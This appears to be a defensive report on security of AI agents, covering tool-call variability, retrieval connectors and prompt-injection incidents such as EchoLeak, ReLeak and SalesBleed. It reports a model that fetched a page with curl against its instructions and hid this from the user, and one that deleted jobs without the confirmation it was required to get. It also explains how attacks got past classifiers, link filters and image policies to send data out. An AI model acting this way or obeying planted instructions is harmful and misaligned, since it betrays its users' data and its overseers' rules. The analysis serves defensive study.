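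Yagubyan also scored whether each run succeeded. Model-task combinations with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90 succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Argument consistency did not correlate significantly with success (the correlation was 0.12), and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments "benign". The scoring method accounts for part of the link between tool sequences and success, because it counted a run that left out a required tool as a failure.

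The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and they include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, tested two newer ones in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model handled 100 synthetic cases three times, half of them transaction alerts and half errors in financial data. Khatchadourian, who works at IBM, measured the share of runs that matched the most common result for their case:

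| Model | Final decision | Tool names in order | Names, arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

With three runs per case, the lowest possible score is 33.3%, so the right-hand column shows much less agreement than it may seem to. The score also counts harmless rewording as a difference. In one case, though, rewording changed the evidence a run found. All three runs of Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate the problem to a person. One run searched for past fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases that staff had resolved by escalation.

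Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The models used similar types of action from run to run but varied more in the order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, possibly because larger models have more ways to do a task. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, a page of results from the same project, reports a sequence consistency of 0.73 on airline customer service, using the same formula as Yagubyan's tool-sequence similarity. This is lower than Yagubyan's 0.87, but the airline tasks are conversations with a simulated customer, whose replies can also vary.

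Even current models can produce largely the same outcomes when a task is repeated. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. The model fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs and six in none, so full completion varied on only two. The steps a model takes can also repeat when the task leaves little choice. Khatchadourian gave two small open models a reconciliation task that always needed the same four tools, and in every group of eight valid runs the calls, arguments and decisions matched exactly.

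### Arguments that security rules depend on

Yagubyan's finding that argument variation is benign is reasonable for task success. Most of the variation was in arguments such as search phrases and message wording, and a meeting invitation works equally well with either of two subject lines.

Security rules often depend on a few particular arguments. Two calls to the same tool can differ only in these arguments. An email may go to the customer or to a stranger, and a web request may go to the shop's own site or to an attacker's. A refund may be for £38 or £380, and a database query may return one order or every order.

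An average over all arguments hides these differences. Suppose two runs each send an email with a recipient, a subject and a body. If the recipient is the same but the subject and body differ, the runs share one of five distinct values, and argument consistency is 0.2. If only the recipient differs, they share two of four, and the score is 0.5, so a change of recipient counts as the smaller difference.

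The scoring checked some important arguments. One task required the recipient to be Alice, so a message to anyone else would have counted as a failure. But no criterion penalised extra calls. A run that sent Alice the right message and also searched the rest of the inbox would have passed, although a company might consider that search a breach.

Newer models also get amounts wrong. On the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of rule violation across all the models. They did not measure how often the amount changed between runs of the same task, so a model could have made the same error every time.

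The right scope for a query is harder to specify than the right recipient. In the Qwen3-32B example, the agent that searched the whole directory succeeded and the one that searched a single file failed, so a rule confining searches to one file would have blocked the successful run. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) studied Adobe's deployed assistant for questions about product documentation. They asked it 739 questions ten times each and compared pairs of runs that gave different answers. In 43.9% of those pairs, the runs first diverged in how they searched. The assistant found the correct page at least once for 69.4% of questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. Varying the search changes which documents enter the context, and therefore which text can influence later calls.

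### Effects on sequence lists, anomaly detection and gateways

An allow-list of call sequences permits only the sequences its designers have approved. It suits a conventional application, whose code can produce only certain sequences. For the shop's assistant, a list of exact sequences would block many legitimate runs. In older data from eight model set-ups, Khatchadourian found 122 cases in which every run reached the same decision but the tool sequence varied. In 17 cases only the order changed, and in 58 the runs used the same tools a different number of times. A list that ignored order and repetition would allow those 75 cases, but in the other 47 the runs used different tools.

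Loosening the list makes it less useful, and even a strict list can't reliably separate proper use from harmful use if it contains only tool names. For example, "look up order, issue refund, send email" describes both a proper refund and one that sends a customer's details to a stranger.

Anomaly detection compares each run with normal behaviour and raises an alert when they differ. If the assistant handles 10,000 emails a day and 30% of ordinary runs depart from the most common tool sequence, which is close to the share in Khatchadourian's newer tests, staff would receive 3,000 false alerts a day. Comparing raw commands would produce even more alerts. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which compared the first five commands of repeated debugging runs, warns that even a changed option or a different order counts as divergence.

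Some detectors use summary statistics instead. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes measuring how widely an agent's runs spread across different paths and tools. This could reveal that an agent has become erratic, but an attack that follows the usual path and changes only the recipient would not affect either measure. Yagubyan's check on the first two calls could miss hostile text that reaches the assistant only when it opens a document at the third or fourth step.

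Monitoring also depends on complete records. When Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the record of every run in a perfectly consistent set, the consistency score stayed perfect. Comparing the records with a separate log, written as each tool finished, exposed every deletion. Investigators also cannot count on rerunning the agent to see what it did. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that records the model's outputs and, on replay, reports how often the actions match.

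An API gateway receives each request before it reaches the API and checks it against fixed rules. Changes in the order of calls cause few problems, because the gateway can check each call separately. Limits on the number of calls are harder to set. In Gupta and colleagues' study, 20.1% of the diverging pairs first differed in the number of simultaneous searches in the first round. For one question, the assistant started with four searches on one run and three on another. A limit of three would have blocked an ordinary run, but a generous limit leaves more room for misuse.

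A gateway can enforce rules about arguments if it has the data to check them against. A rule that the refund must be a positive number under £500 would let through £380 for a £38 kettle. The gateway needs the order total to catch that mistake, and the address on the customer's account to check the recipient. Conventional refund code often takes the amount and recipient from the order itself, as the shop's old form did, but when a model supplies them, the application has to check them.

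### When a model uses a different tool to get around a rule

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a case in which a near-final version of the model used a tool that its instructions ruled out. The model's page-fetching tool could not open a web page. Its instructions were to tell the user that the content was unavailable, and not to fetch the page with other commands. The model fetched it with curl, a command-line program for transferring data. In its reasoning text, the model mentioned the rule but argued that a strict reading "makes the restriction absurd". It did not tell the user that it had broken the rule.

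A record of tool names would show only that the model ran a command, which is routine for a coding agent. The evidence is in the tool call's argument, which contains curl and the web address. Blocking that address in the page-fetching tool would not have stopped the command, but a block on the network connection that both tools use could have stopped both.

The model behaved unpredictably without being attacked, but Anthropic does not report running the same request again, so the case does not show how much the behaviour varies between runs. Anthropic saw attempts to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, which could still mean nearly 100 such completions in a million.

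Checking the arguments would not catch every broken rule. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, a reminder required Opus 5 to get the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn before deleting data. The model treated the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient and deleted 120 jobs. The call itself doesn't show whether the user confirmed the deletion, so the application would need its own record of that to enforce the rule.

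## How retrieval connectors let outside text reach the model

When the shop's assistant searches its policy documents, a retrieval connector determines which passages the model receives. Anyone who can write to a connected mailbox or folder can therefore get text to the model, and many of these people have no account on the assistant. The same question can also return different passages as the stored documents change, so testers can easily miss a document that an attacker has planted.

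### From a shared folder to the context

Engineers call this use of a connector retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose the shop keeps its returns policy in a shared folder, and an administrator gives the connector permission to read that folder. The connector then synchronises, meaning it copies the documents and later picks up any changes. (Some connectors keep no copy and search the original system each time.) Software splits each document into short passages, or chunks, because a whole policy manual would take up too much of the context.

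A smaller model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The application converts the question $q$ in the same way and compares it with each passage $d$, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If a question about a cracked kettle has the embedding (3, 4) and the returns policy has (4, 3), their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A staff rota with the embedding (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 to the question.

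An index stores the embeddings in a form that the application can search quickly. The application ranks the matches and places the text of the top few in the context. Outsiders can affect several of these steps:

| Step | Who can affect it | Whose permissions apply | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission grant | Administrator or user | The user's, or a service account's | The grant covers more than the task needs |
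| Synchronisation | Anyone who can write to the source | The connector's | The copy keeps old text or old access rules |
| Splitting | The document's author | None | A passage loses the heading or sender's name that showed its origin |
| Embedding | The document's author | None | The author words a passage to resemble likely questions |
| Indexing | The index's operator | Access labels from the source | A label is wrong or missing |
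| Search | The person asking | That person's, if the application filters results | The search returns documents the person may not read |
| Ranking | Authors of all competing documents | None | A hostile passage outranks the correct one |
| Placement in the context | The application's developers | None | A stranger's text sits beside private records |

A connector may read only what the current user can read, or it may use a service account that can read everything. Arceo and Narsing warn that agents often call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's. The assistant could then show a shop worker the contents of a salary file that the worker cannot open.

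Copied permissions can also go out of date. If a manager restricts a document at 10 a.m. and the connector next synchronises at midnight, the assistant may keep quoting it to everyone until then.

### Permissions in a shared index

Many software companies serve several customers, or tenants, from the same system. Suppose one company hosts assistants for a hundred shops and keeps all their documents in one index. A search ranks passages by how well they match the question, so the top result for one shop's question may come from another shop's supplier contract.

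Arceo and Narsing therefore add a second condition to the search. For a user $u$, a question $q$ and a collection $D$, the application should return only

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \;\land\; P(u, d) = \text{permit}\}$$

where $\theta$ is the lowest acceptable relevance and $P$ is the access policy. They tested this rule on 300 synthetic documents belonging to three tenants. In 300 further requests, a user from one tenant asked about another tenant's documents. Without the access condition, 98% to 100% of these requests returned at least one forbidden passage. With it, none did.

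They also typed 90 prompt injections into the system, such as attempts to impersonate someone in another role. Without the condition, 62% to 80% of these retrieved another tenant's data, mostly because the search was working normally. With the condition, the figure was again zero, because the forbidden passages never reached the model and it could not reveal them however the prompt was worded.

The check has to run on a server that the user does not control because, as Arceo and Narsing point out, a compromised client program could skip a check on the user's side. The database should also apply the condition during the search, not afterwards. In one test, the application fetched five times as many passages as it needed and then removed the forbidden ones. It found all the relevant passages when the collection held 100, but only 0.2% of them when the collection held 50,000, because other tenants'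 passages had filled the list. Nothing leaked, but the assistant would have had little to answer from.

These results concern the access policy, which determines who may read a document regardless of who wrote it. An employee is allowed to read an email sent to them by an attacker, so $P(u, d)$ returns "permit" and the attacker's text can enter the context. Even a perfect access filter, which would keep one shop's contracts away from another shop's staff, would let that email through.

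### Reaching the model without an account

Each retrieval connector lets everyone who can write to its source get text to the model. At the shop, that includes a customer who emails the support address, a visitor who files a ticket through the contact form, and a supplier who edits a shared price list. Before the shop had an assistant, an outsider who wanted its internal records needed a password, a dishonest employee or a flaw in the software. Now an outsider can also try to get them through text that a connector retrieves.

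Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attacker who has no inside access and cannot use the company's assistant, but can send an email that passes the spam filter. An employee must then use the assistant at least occasionally for ordinary work, such as summarising recent messages.

Researchers have shown attacks of this kind on more than one enterprise product. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an indirect prompt injection against Atlassian's agent, Rovo. Data from two other Atlassian products reached the attacker's server logs: tickets from Jira, which companies use to track work, and documents from Confluence, which they use to share knowledge. The attack worked even though an organisation-wide setting restricted web search.

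Planted text can do harm without containing instructions. A supplier who changes "30 days" to "90 days" in a shared returns guide could cause the assistant to approve refunds that the shop should refuse. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured the effect of such falsehoods by altering names and numbers, or adding negations, in up to three retrieved passages. It counted how often the model failed to give an answer that it had got right with clean passages. This happened in 0.4% of cases with no passage altered, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

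For many of the lost answers, the model refused to answer rather than stating something false. It repeated an altered detail in 11% to 24% of runs, depending on how many passages Fasolino had changed. The test used one small model and 37 questions, with a prompt instructing the model to answer only from the passages. The exact rates may not apply to other systems, but many enterprise assistants have a similar instruction, which makes them more dependent on whoever writes the documents.

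### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee a single email. They called the attack EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the lab's own account.

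EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack still depended on the employee asking Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

The email first had to get past Microsoft's classifiers, which are meant to detect hidden instructions to an AI system. Aim Labs worded it as instructions to the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Ordinary work emails also contain instructions, and this one passed the classifiers.

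The email remained in the mailbox. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search found the email and placed it in the context, possibly alongside confidential files. An access check would not have blocked this, because the employee had permission to read all of the material.

The model followed the email's instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into a web address on the attacker's server. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside an organisation causes the model to use the organisation's internal data.

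Copilot had no tool for sending email, so the attack needed another way to send data out. Copilot's answers use Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, and Microsoft's filter removed links to outside sites before showing an answer. The filter removed links written in the usual notation, in which the address directly follows the link's text, but missed a standard alternative that gives the address separately. The attacker's link got through this way, although the employee would still have had to click on it.

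Aim Labs removed the need for a click by having the model write an image instead of a link. Browsers load images automatically, and each request sends the image's full address to the server, so the server's owner receives any stolen data in that address.

The Copilot page had another defence, a content security policy that lists the domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's domain was not on the list, but several of Microsoft's own services were. Aim Labs found a SharePoint address that would forward a request to an outside server, but only after the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams address that did the same without an invitation. Chat services normally preview outside content, and it is reasonable for a Microsoft page to allow images from Microsoft domains, but the combination let requests from the page reach the attacker's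 server.

The email also included an instruction to the reader not to refer to it, so Copilot did not list the email as a source in its answer. An employee might have noticed only what looked like a broken image.

The link filter had an ordinary programming gap that conventional web security could have closed. Most of the other components were working normally. A team that reviewed the mailbox, search, image loading and Teams service separately could have approved each of them.

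GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the vulnerability's public record, lists two severity scores out of ten. Microsoft rated the vulnerability 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both assessed the attack as simple, requiring no account and no action by the victim, with a high loss of confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because it also includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk that an attacker could alter data.

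Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. Aim Labs published the attack on 11 June. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers had been affected, and the record lists no known exploitation. According to Reddy and Gujral, who worked only from public material, Microsoft's changes included removing the alternative link notation and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly gave organisations ways to limit Copilot's use of outside messages.

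Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on an application built on a language model. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. The general method was familiar, but in EchoLeak ordinary retrieval delivered the hostile document. By Ravia's comparison, earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at such a document or could steal only limited data.

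Outside email remained a way in after the fix. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three new zero-click attacks on the same product, which the same laboratory, now part of Cato Networks, published on 3 December 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), all three again began with an email that Copilot retrieved during a legitimate request. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran, even though Microsoft stated in its documentation that the code environment blocked outgoing traffic. Microsoft had patched all three flaws by 15 November, and Cato knows of no real-world attacks. Both Aim and Cato sell protection against such attacks, but Microsoft's patches support the central claim that the flaws were real.

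Attacks on Copilot can also work without planted text. The Next Web reports that SearchLeak, which Microsoft rated critical in June 2026, started with a crafted link that the victim had to click.

### Why the same question can retrieve different passages

EchoLeak worked only if Copilot retrieved the email, and retrieval can vary even when the question stays the same. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, measured this on Reddit Answers, a service that finds posts on the discussion site Reddit and writes an answer from them. They sent it 10,000 questions three times, with about five hours between rounds. Half the questions came from large communities and half from smaller ones:

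| Measure | Large communities | Small communities |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs with identical sources | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Questions with identical sources in all three runs | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Near-identical answers when sources matched | 89.6% | 74.8% |
| Near-identical answers when sources differed | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that essentially all the variation comes from retrieval. The contrast is striking, but they could compare only the sources the service listed, and they did not control which runs retrieved the same posts. Questions with stable sources may also have stable answers for some other reason. In the small communities, a quarter of the pairs with matching sources still gave noticeably different text, so the model or its settings probably contributed some of the variation.

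The 0.01% figure can also be misread, because "near-identical" meant a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the embeddings of two answers. The median similarity across all pairs was about 0.9, so most answers said similar things in different words.

The search method may be one reason retrieval results vary. Large systems use approximate search because comparing a question with every stored embedding is slow. Some methods group the embeddings into clusters and search only the nearest ones. Others link each embedding to its neighbours and follow the links towards the question. Building these clusters and links involves random choices, which could cause the variation.

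For *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang and Tallent (2025) built a testing tool called ReproRAG and ran each query five times under controlled conditions. With fixed random seeds and the same stored embeddings, every approximate retrieval method returned the same documents in the same order each time, on CPUs, on a GPU and across a cluster of four machines. The embedding models were also perfectly repeatable, with or without the software's deterministic settings.

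The two studies are compatible because Wang and Tallent kept the collection fixed, while Reddit gains posts and votes all day. Reddit's service may also rewrite questions or send them to different servers, and outsiders cannot tell which of these caused the changes. ReproRAG shows that approximate search can be repeatable, but not that any particular commercial connector is.

Wang and Tallent then tested the effect of adding documents. They started with about 7,920 documents, recorded the top 50 for each of 100 queries, added 1,980 more documents and searched again. On average, about 80% of the original results stayed in the top 50. With one method, the share ranged from 64% to 92% across queries. The documents that stayed kept their order, so the only change was that new documents had pushed others off the list. The new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection and displaced about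 a fifth of the results, roughly what one would expect if they were no more relevant than the old ones. An attacker's document could reach the top 50 more often than these did, because the attacker can write it to match likely questions.

Replacing the embedding model has a larger effect. When Wang and Tallent ran the same queries with three different models, the top 50 results from any two had only 43% to 54% of their documents in common. A provider that upgrades its embedding model could therefore change much of what an assistant retrieves, even if the language model and the documents stay the same.

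Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, tested whether a growing collection also changes the final answers. The study put 400 factual questions to a model that received the top eight documents from a set of web pages, and then expanded the set sevenfold. On a repeat search of each frozen collection, the retrieved text matched exactly, as in Wang and Tallent's tests. The model's wording still varied, so Ning asked every question twice at each size and subtracted the ordinary disagreement between repeats:

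$$\text{excess change} = 21.125\% - 10.875\% = 10.25 \text{ points}$$

The first figure is how often answers from the small and large collections differed in meaning, and the second is how often two answers from the same collection did. Without subtracting the second from the first, Ning would have attributed about twice as much change to the larger collection as it caused.

Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, because the larger collection corrected some answers and made others wrong. On 40 of the 400 questions, the model gave one answer twice with the small collection and a different answer twice with the large one. For example, it named a ship called the Devastator both times before the expansion and one called the Executor both times after it. On a second set of 200 questions, only five changed in this way. These figures are not estimates of daily change, because a sevenfold expansion is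 much larger than a normal day's synchronisation. They do show that a team watching only average accuracy could miss changes to individual answers.

### Why a clean test can miss a planted document

A planted document affects the model only when a search retrieves it, and that depends on the question and on everything else in the index. Suppose the shop's assistant takes the five best passages for each question. A tester asks, "Can I return a cracked kettle?" Five genuine passages score between 0.74 and 0.88, and a planted one scores 0.71. The planted passage is left out, so the assistant gives a proper answer however many times the tester repeats the question.

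The following week, an employee deletes an old policy that had supplied one of the five passages. The planted passage moves up to fifth place and enters the context. None of this is random, so a fixed seed, greedy decoding and repeatable search would not have helped the tester find the planted passage.

Repeating one question is a poor way to look for planted text. In the Reddit study, Goyal and colleagues wrote each question from a real post, so they knew of at least one relevant document. The service retrieved that post for only 35.7% of questions from large communities and 42.6% from small ones. For a given question, it was highly consistent between runs in either finding or missing the post, even though the full list of sources often changed. A search that misses a document will therefore often miss it again when repeated, and a customer who words the question differently may be the first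 to retrieve it.

Attackers face the same uncertainty and can reduce it. In the Reddit study, the odds of retrieval roughly doubled when a post stood out from its closest rival in the same community by one more standard deviation. Ravia describes "RAG spraying", in which an attacker sends many emails, or one long email that the software splits into many chunks. Each chunk can match different questions. Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they divided their email into sections on different office topics. Copilot then retrieved it for questions on various subjects, although Ravia does not say how often.

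Even a low retrieval rate can matter in a busy company. If a connector retrieves a planted email for 2% of the questions that employees ask, a test with 50 randomly chosen questions has about a 36% chance of missing it ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). If employees ask 200 questions a day, the connector would retrieve the email about four times a day.

Even retrieving a stored instruction may not reveal the compromise. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes how such an instruction could stay dormant until a later email supplies the condition that activates it.

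Testers can learn more by examining retrieval and the model separately. To test retrieval, they can search the index with many differently worded questions to see which ones return a suspicious document, and repeat the searches when the documents or the embedding model change. To test the model, they can place the document directly in the context, as Fasolino did with altered passages, and see how the model responds.

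## How tools add entry points and ways out

A retrieval connector brings outside text to the model. A tool can do the same through its results, and it also lets the model act on what it has read. If the model has a refund tool, a hidden paragraph in a customer's email can lead it to issue a refund the shop doesn't owe.

An attacker may be able to influence several parts of a tool, and different people control each one:

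| Part | Who can influence it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The tool's publisher | The model prefers this tool, or uses other tools differently |
| Arguments | Anyone whose text is in the context | A wrong amount or recipient, or private data sent to the tool's operator |
| Result | The tool's operator, and anyone who can write to the data it returns | Hostile instructions or false facts enter the context |
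| Credentials | The user or administrator who grants them | An outsider gets the use of permissions they don't have |
| Server | Its operator, and anyone who breaks into it | The description or results change after the company has approved the tool |

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers and describes a general trade-off between flexibility and security. An agent that can use any tool, plan its own steps and change records is more useful than one with a few read-only functions, but it gives attackers more places to start. The paper classes tool tampering as an attack that an outsider can carry out without talking to the agent.

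### How a description influences the choice of tool

Before the model chooses a tool, the application puts the name, description and parameters of every available tool in the context. The tool's publisher usually writes this text, and it may not be true. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a publisher could gain by rewriting it.

Sneh and colleagues took ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, and offered the model five real, similar tools for each. They sent 100 user requests per task and counted how often the model picked a given tool. The attacker could change that tool's name and description but not its parameters. Over ten rounds, a language model proposed new wording, using the selection rate of each version to guide the next. The researchers kept the best version. They also tried a simpler attack that added the same few sentences of praise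 to each tool's description.

| Model | Original wording | Best of ten rounds | Fixed praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The original rates are all close to 20% because they are averages over five competing tools. Taking the best of ten rounds slightly overstates the attack's success, since some of the best scores will have been lucky, but a few points of luck can't explain a rise from 20% to 82%. Fixed praise worked better than the ten-round search on five of the six models, so an attacker needs very little skill. Newer models may be harder to influence.

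The attack makes the attacker's tool the one the model is most likely to choose. It doesn't rely on variation between runs, because a model that always chose the most likely tool would choose the attacker's every time.

A publisher whose tool is called more often also receives more data, because the arguments contain details from users' requests. A weather service may receive only the name of a city. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* gives a more serious example from Microsoft, in which a company's finance agent uses an outside MCP server to add details to invoices. The server's operator leaves the tool's visible name and summary unchanged but edits the description that the model reads, adding an instruction to collect unpaid invoices and attach them to the call. The user may see the task finish normally. The agent sends the invoices to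 the attacker's server as an argument, so the attacker needs no separate way to get the data out.

A tool can influence the model without being called, because the model reads all the tools' descriptions in the same context. Sneh and colleagues cite work by Beurer-Kellner and Fischer in which a description from one MCP server changed how an agent used other tools and exposed private messages.

### Arguments and results

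The model writes a tool's arguments, so anyone whose text it has read may be able to influence them, even if that text contains no instructions. Kim and colleagues describe attacks in which an outsider supplies a false value that the agent later uses in a sensitive operation. If a forged invoice gave a thief's account number, an agent with a payment tool could send the thief a correctly formatted payment.

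The people who influence a tool's result may have no connection with its operator. For example, a courier company runs its own tracking service, but a driver may have typed the delivery note that the service returns. Hostile text in a result can affect the model only if the agent calls that tool during the task.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested how much the position of the hostile text matters. Rashidi gave GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks at temperature zero, each designed to need three tools in order, and added hostile instructions to the result of one tool. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker's target, such as an email address, then appeared in the arguments of a tool that could take actions.

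| Tool whose result held the text | Attack worked | Agent got that far but did not comply | Agent finished first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 of 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 of 20 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 of 20 | 5 | 13 |

The attack never worked at the fourth or fifth position, but the tasks needed only three tools, so the agent had little reason to go that far. Most of the fall from 60% to 10% came from runs in which the agent finished early. Among runs that reached the attack, it worked in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. These samples are too small to show whether the model also became more resistant.

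The order of tool calls can vary between runs, so an agent might on one run never read a tool result that an attacker planted, and on the next run act on it. In one of Rashidi's calendar tasks, the agent called the third tool first, and the attack succeeded.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did not carry out the attack at any position, partly because it was more reluctant to call tools. Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first result, since 12 of the 18 successes occurred there. That share depends on having tested each position equally often, and an attacker who knew about the filter would use a later tool. In the four file-theft tasks, attacks at the second position already succeeded more often than those at the first, three times against two.

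### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a component with legitimate authority that acts on behalf of someone who lacks it. A customer of the shop cannot issue refunds, but the assistant can, and the refund service checks only that the request came from the assistant. If a hidden paragraph in the customer's email causes the assistant to request a refund, the request still has a valid login, the right permissions and the correct format.

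In *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, Underhill (2026) reports that hidden instructions in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service where teams store code and track work, can cause a coding agent to access sensitive data with a developer's permissions. The person who plants the instructions may be able to see much less than the developer who later asks the agent for help.

Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the UK's environment department, lists the confused deputy as a risk of connecting agents to this service. Its example is a bug report with a hidden command to delete a code repository. Keeping all processing inside the user's secure network and authenticated session, as the guidance describes, doesn't prevent this attack, because the bug report is already inside and the developer is entitled to read it. Administrators can limit what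 a confused agent could do by restricting it to certain areas, such as work items or wikis.

An attacker can misuse an assistant's access without writing any instructions for the model. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant that can read a user's mail, documents and calendar. The assistant runs one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click was real, so another browser extension could forge one with six lines of code. Manifold rated the flaw critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking, because it would then read their data silently. The missing check is an ordinary programming error, and the attack does not rely on randomness in the model's output.

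### Counting the paths from sources to actions

Suppose the shop expands its assistant until it can read six sources: customers' emails, contact-form tickets, order records, policy documents, a supplier's price list and a courier's tracking pages. It has eight tools, which search policies, look up orders, look up customers, issue refunds, order replacements, change delivery addresses, send emails and open web pages. Text from any source could be in the context when the model chooses any tool, which gives

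$$6 \times 8 = 48$$

possible pairs of source and action. The old refund form had two paths through its code, and a programmer had written both. No developer wrote any of these 48.

Each additional tool adds six pairs, and each additional source adds eight. In a conventional application, a new function connects only to the code that calls it.

The figure of 48 is an upper bound on the number of paths, counting each pair of source and action once. A longer sequence of calls doesn't raise the total, because it still starts at one source and ends at one action. Not every pair is a flaw, since ordinary code may block some and others are harmless, such as a price list that prompts a policy search. The count doesn't measure how likely an attack is to work on any particular pair.

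The shop can narrow the list by asking which sources outsiders can write to and which tools could then do harm. If only staff can edit the policy documents, outsiders can still put text in the other five sources, including order records, where customers type delivery notes. Five of the tools can change something or send data out: refunds, replacements, address changes, emails and web pages. Opening a web page counts because the address can carry data to the site's owner. This leaves 25 pairs of source and tool to examine first, and there would be just as many with a perfectly repeatable model.

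### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can steal data through the model only if the application has access to private data, takes in untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and has an outbound channel for sending the data out. A company may add these at different times, perhaps with an order lookup first, then a mailbox, and later a web tool, and each addition can look reasonable to a reviewer who considers it alone.

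Simon Willison, a software developer and writer, named this combination the "lethal trifecta". Not every prompt injection attack needs all three parts, although *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) calls the combination the precondition for such attacks. Tricking the shop into paying a refund requires only untrusted content and a tool that pays refunds. Some of the attacks in *GitInject* steal nothing and only cause a reviewer to overlook a flaw.

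Outbound channels are easy to miss because many look like display features. The workplace chat service Slack, for example, opens posted links to create previews. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), a public vulnerability record, describes how this could leak data through a Slack MCP server that Anthropic has since retired. Untrusted text could lead an agent to post a link with private data in its address, and Slack's preview software would then send the data to the attacker without anyone clicking the link. The record rates the flaw 9.3 out of ten. In EchoLeak, an image in Copilot's answer served as a similar outbound channel, and the ReLeak attacks that Simonovich describes also needed no click.

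### SalesBleed

In September 2026, the security company Zenity published SalesBleed, a set of attacks on Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent platform. Companies use Salesforce to keep records of customers and sales. Many of them have a Web-to-Lead form on their public website, which saves each enquiry as a lead, a record of a possible customer.

*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the attack from Zenity's report. An outsider submitted a public form with instructions hidden in it, and an Agentforce agent later processed the record during its normal work. The agent followed the instructions and searched the company's account records for names and deal sizes. It could also have taken contacts and anything else its search tool could reach. The agent acted as a confused deputy, using its much broader read permissions on behalf of an attacker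 who could only fill in the form.

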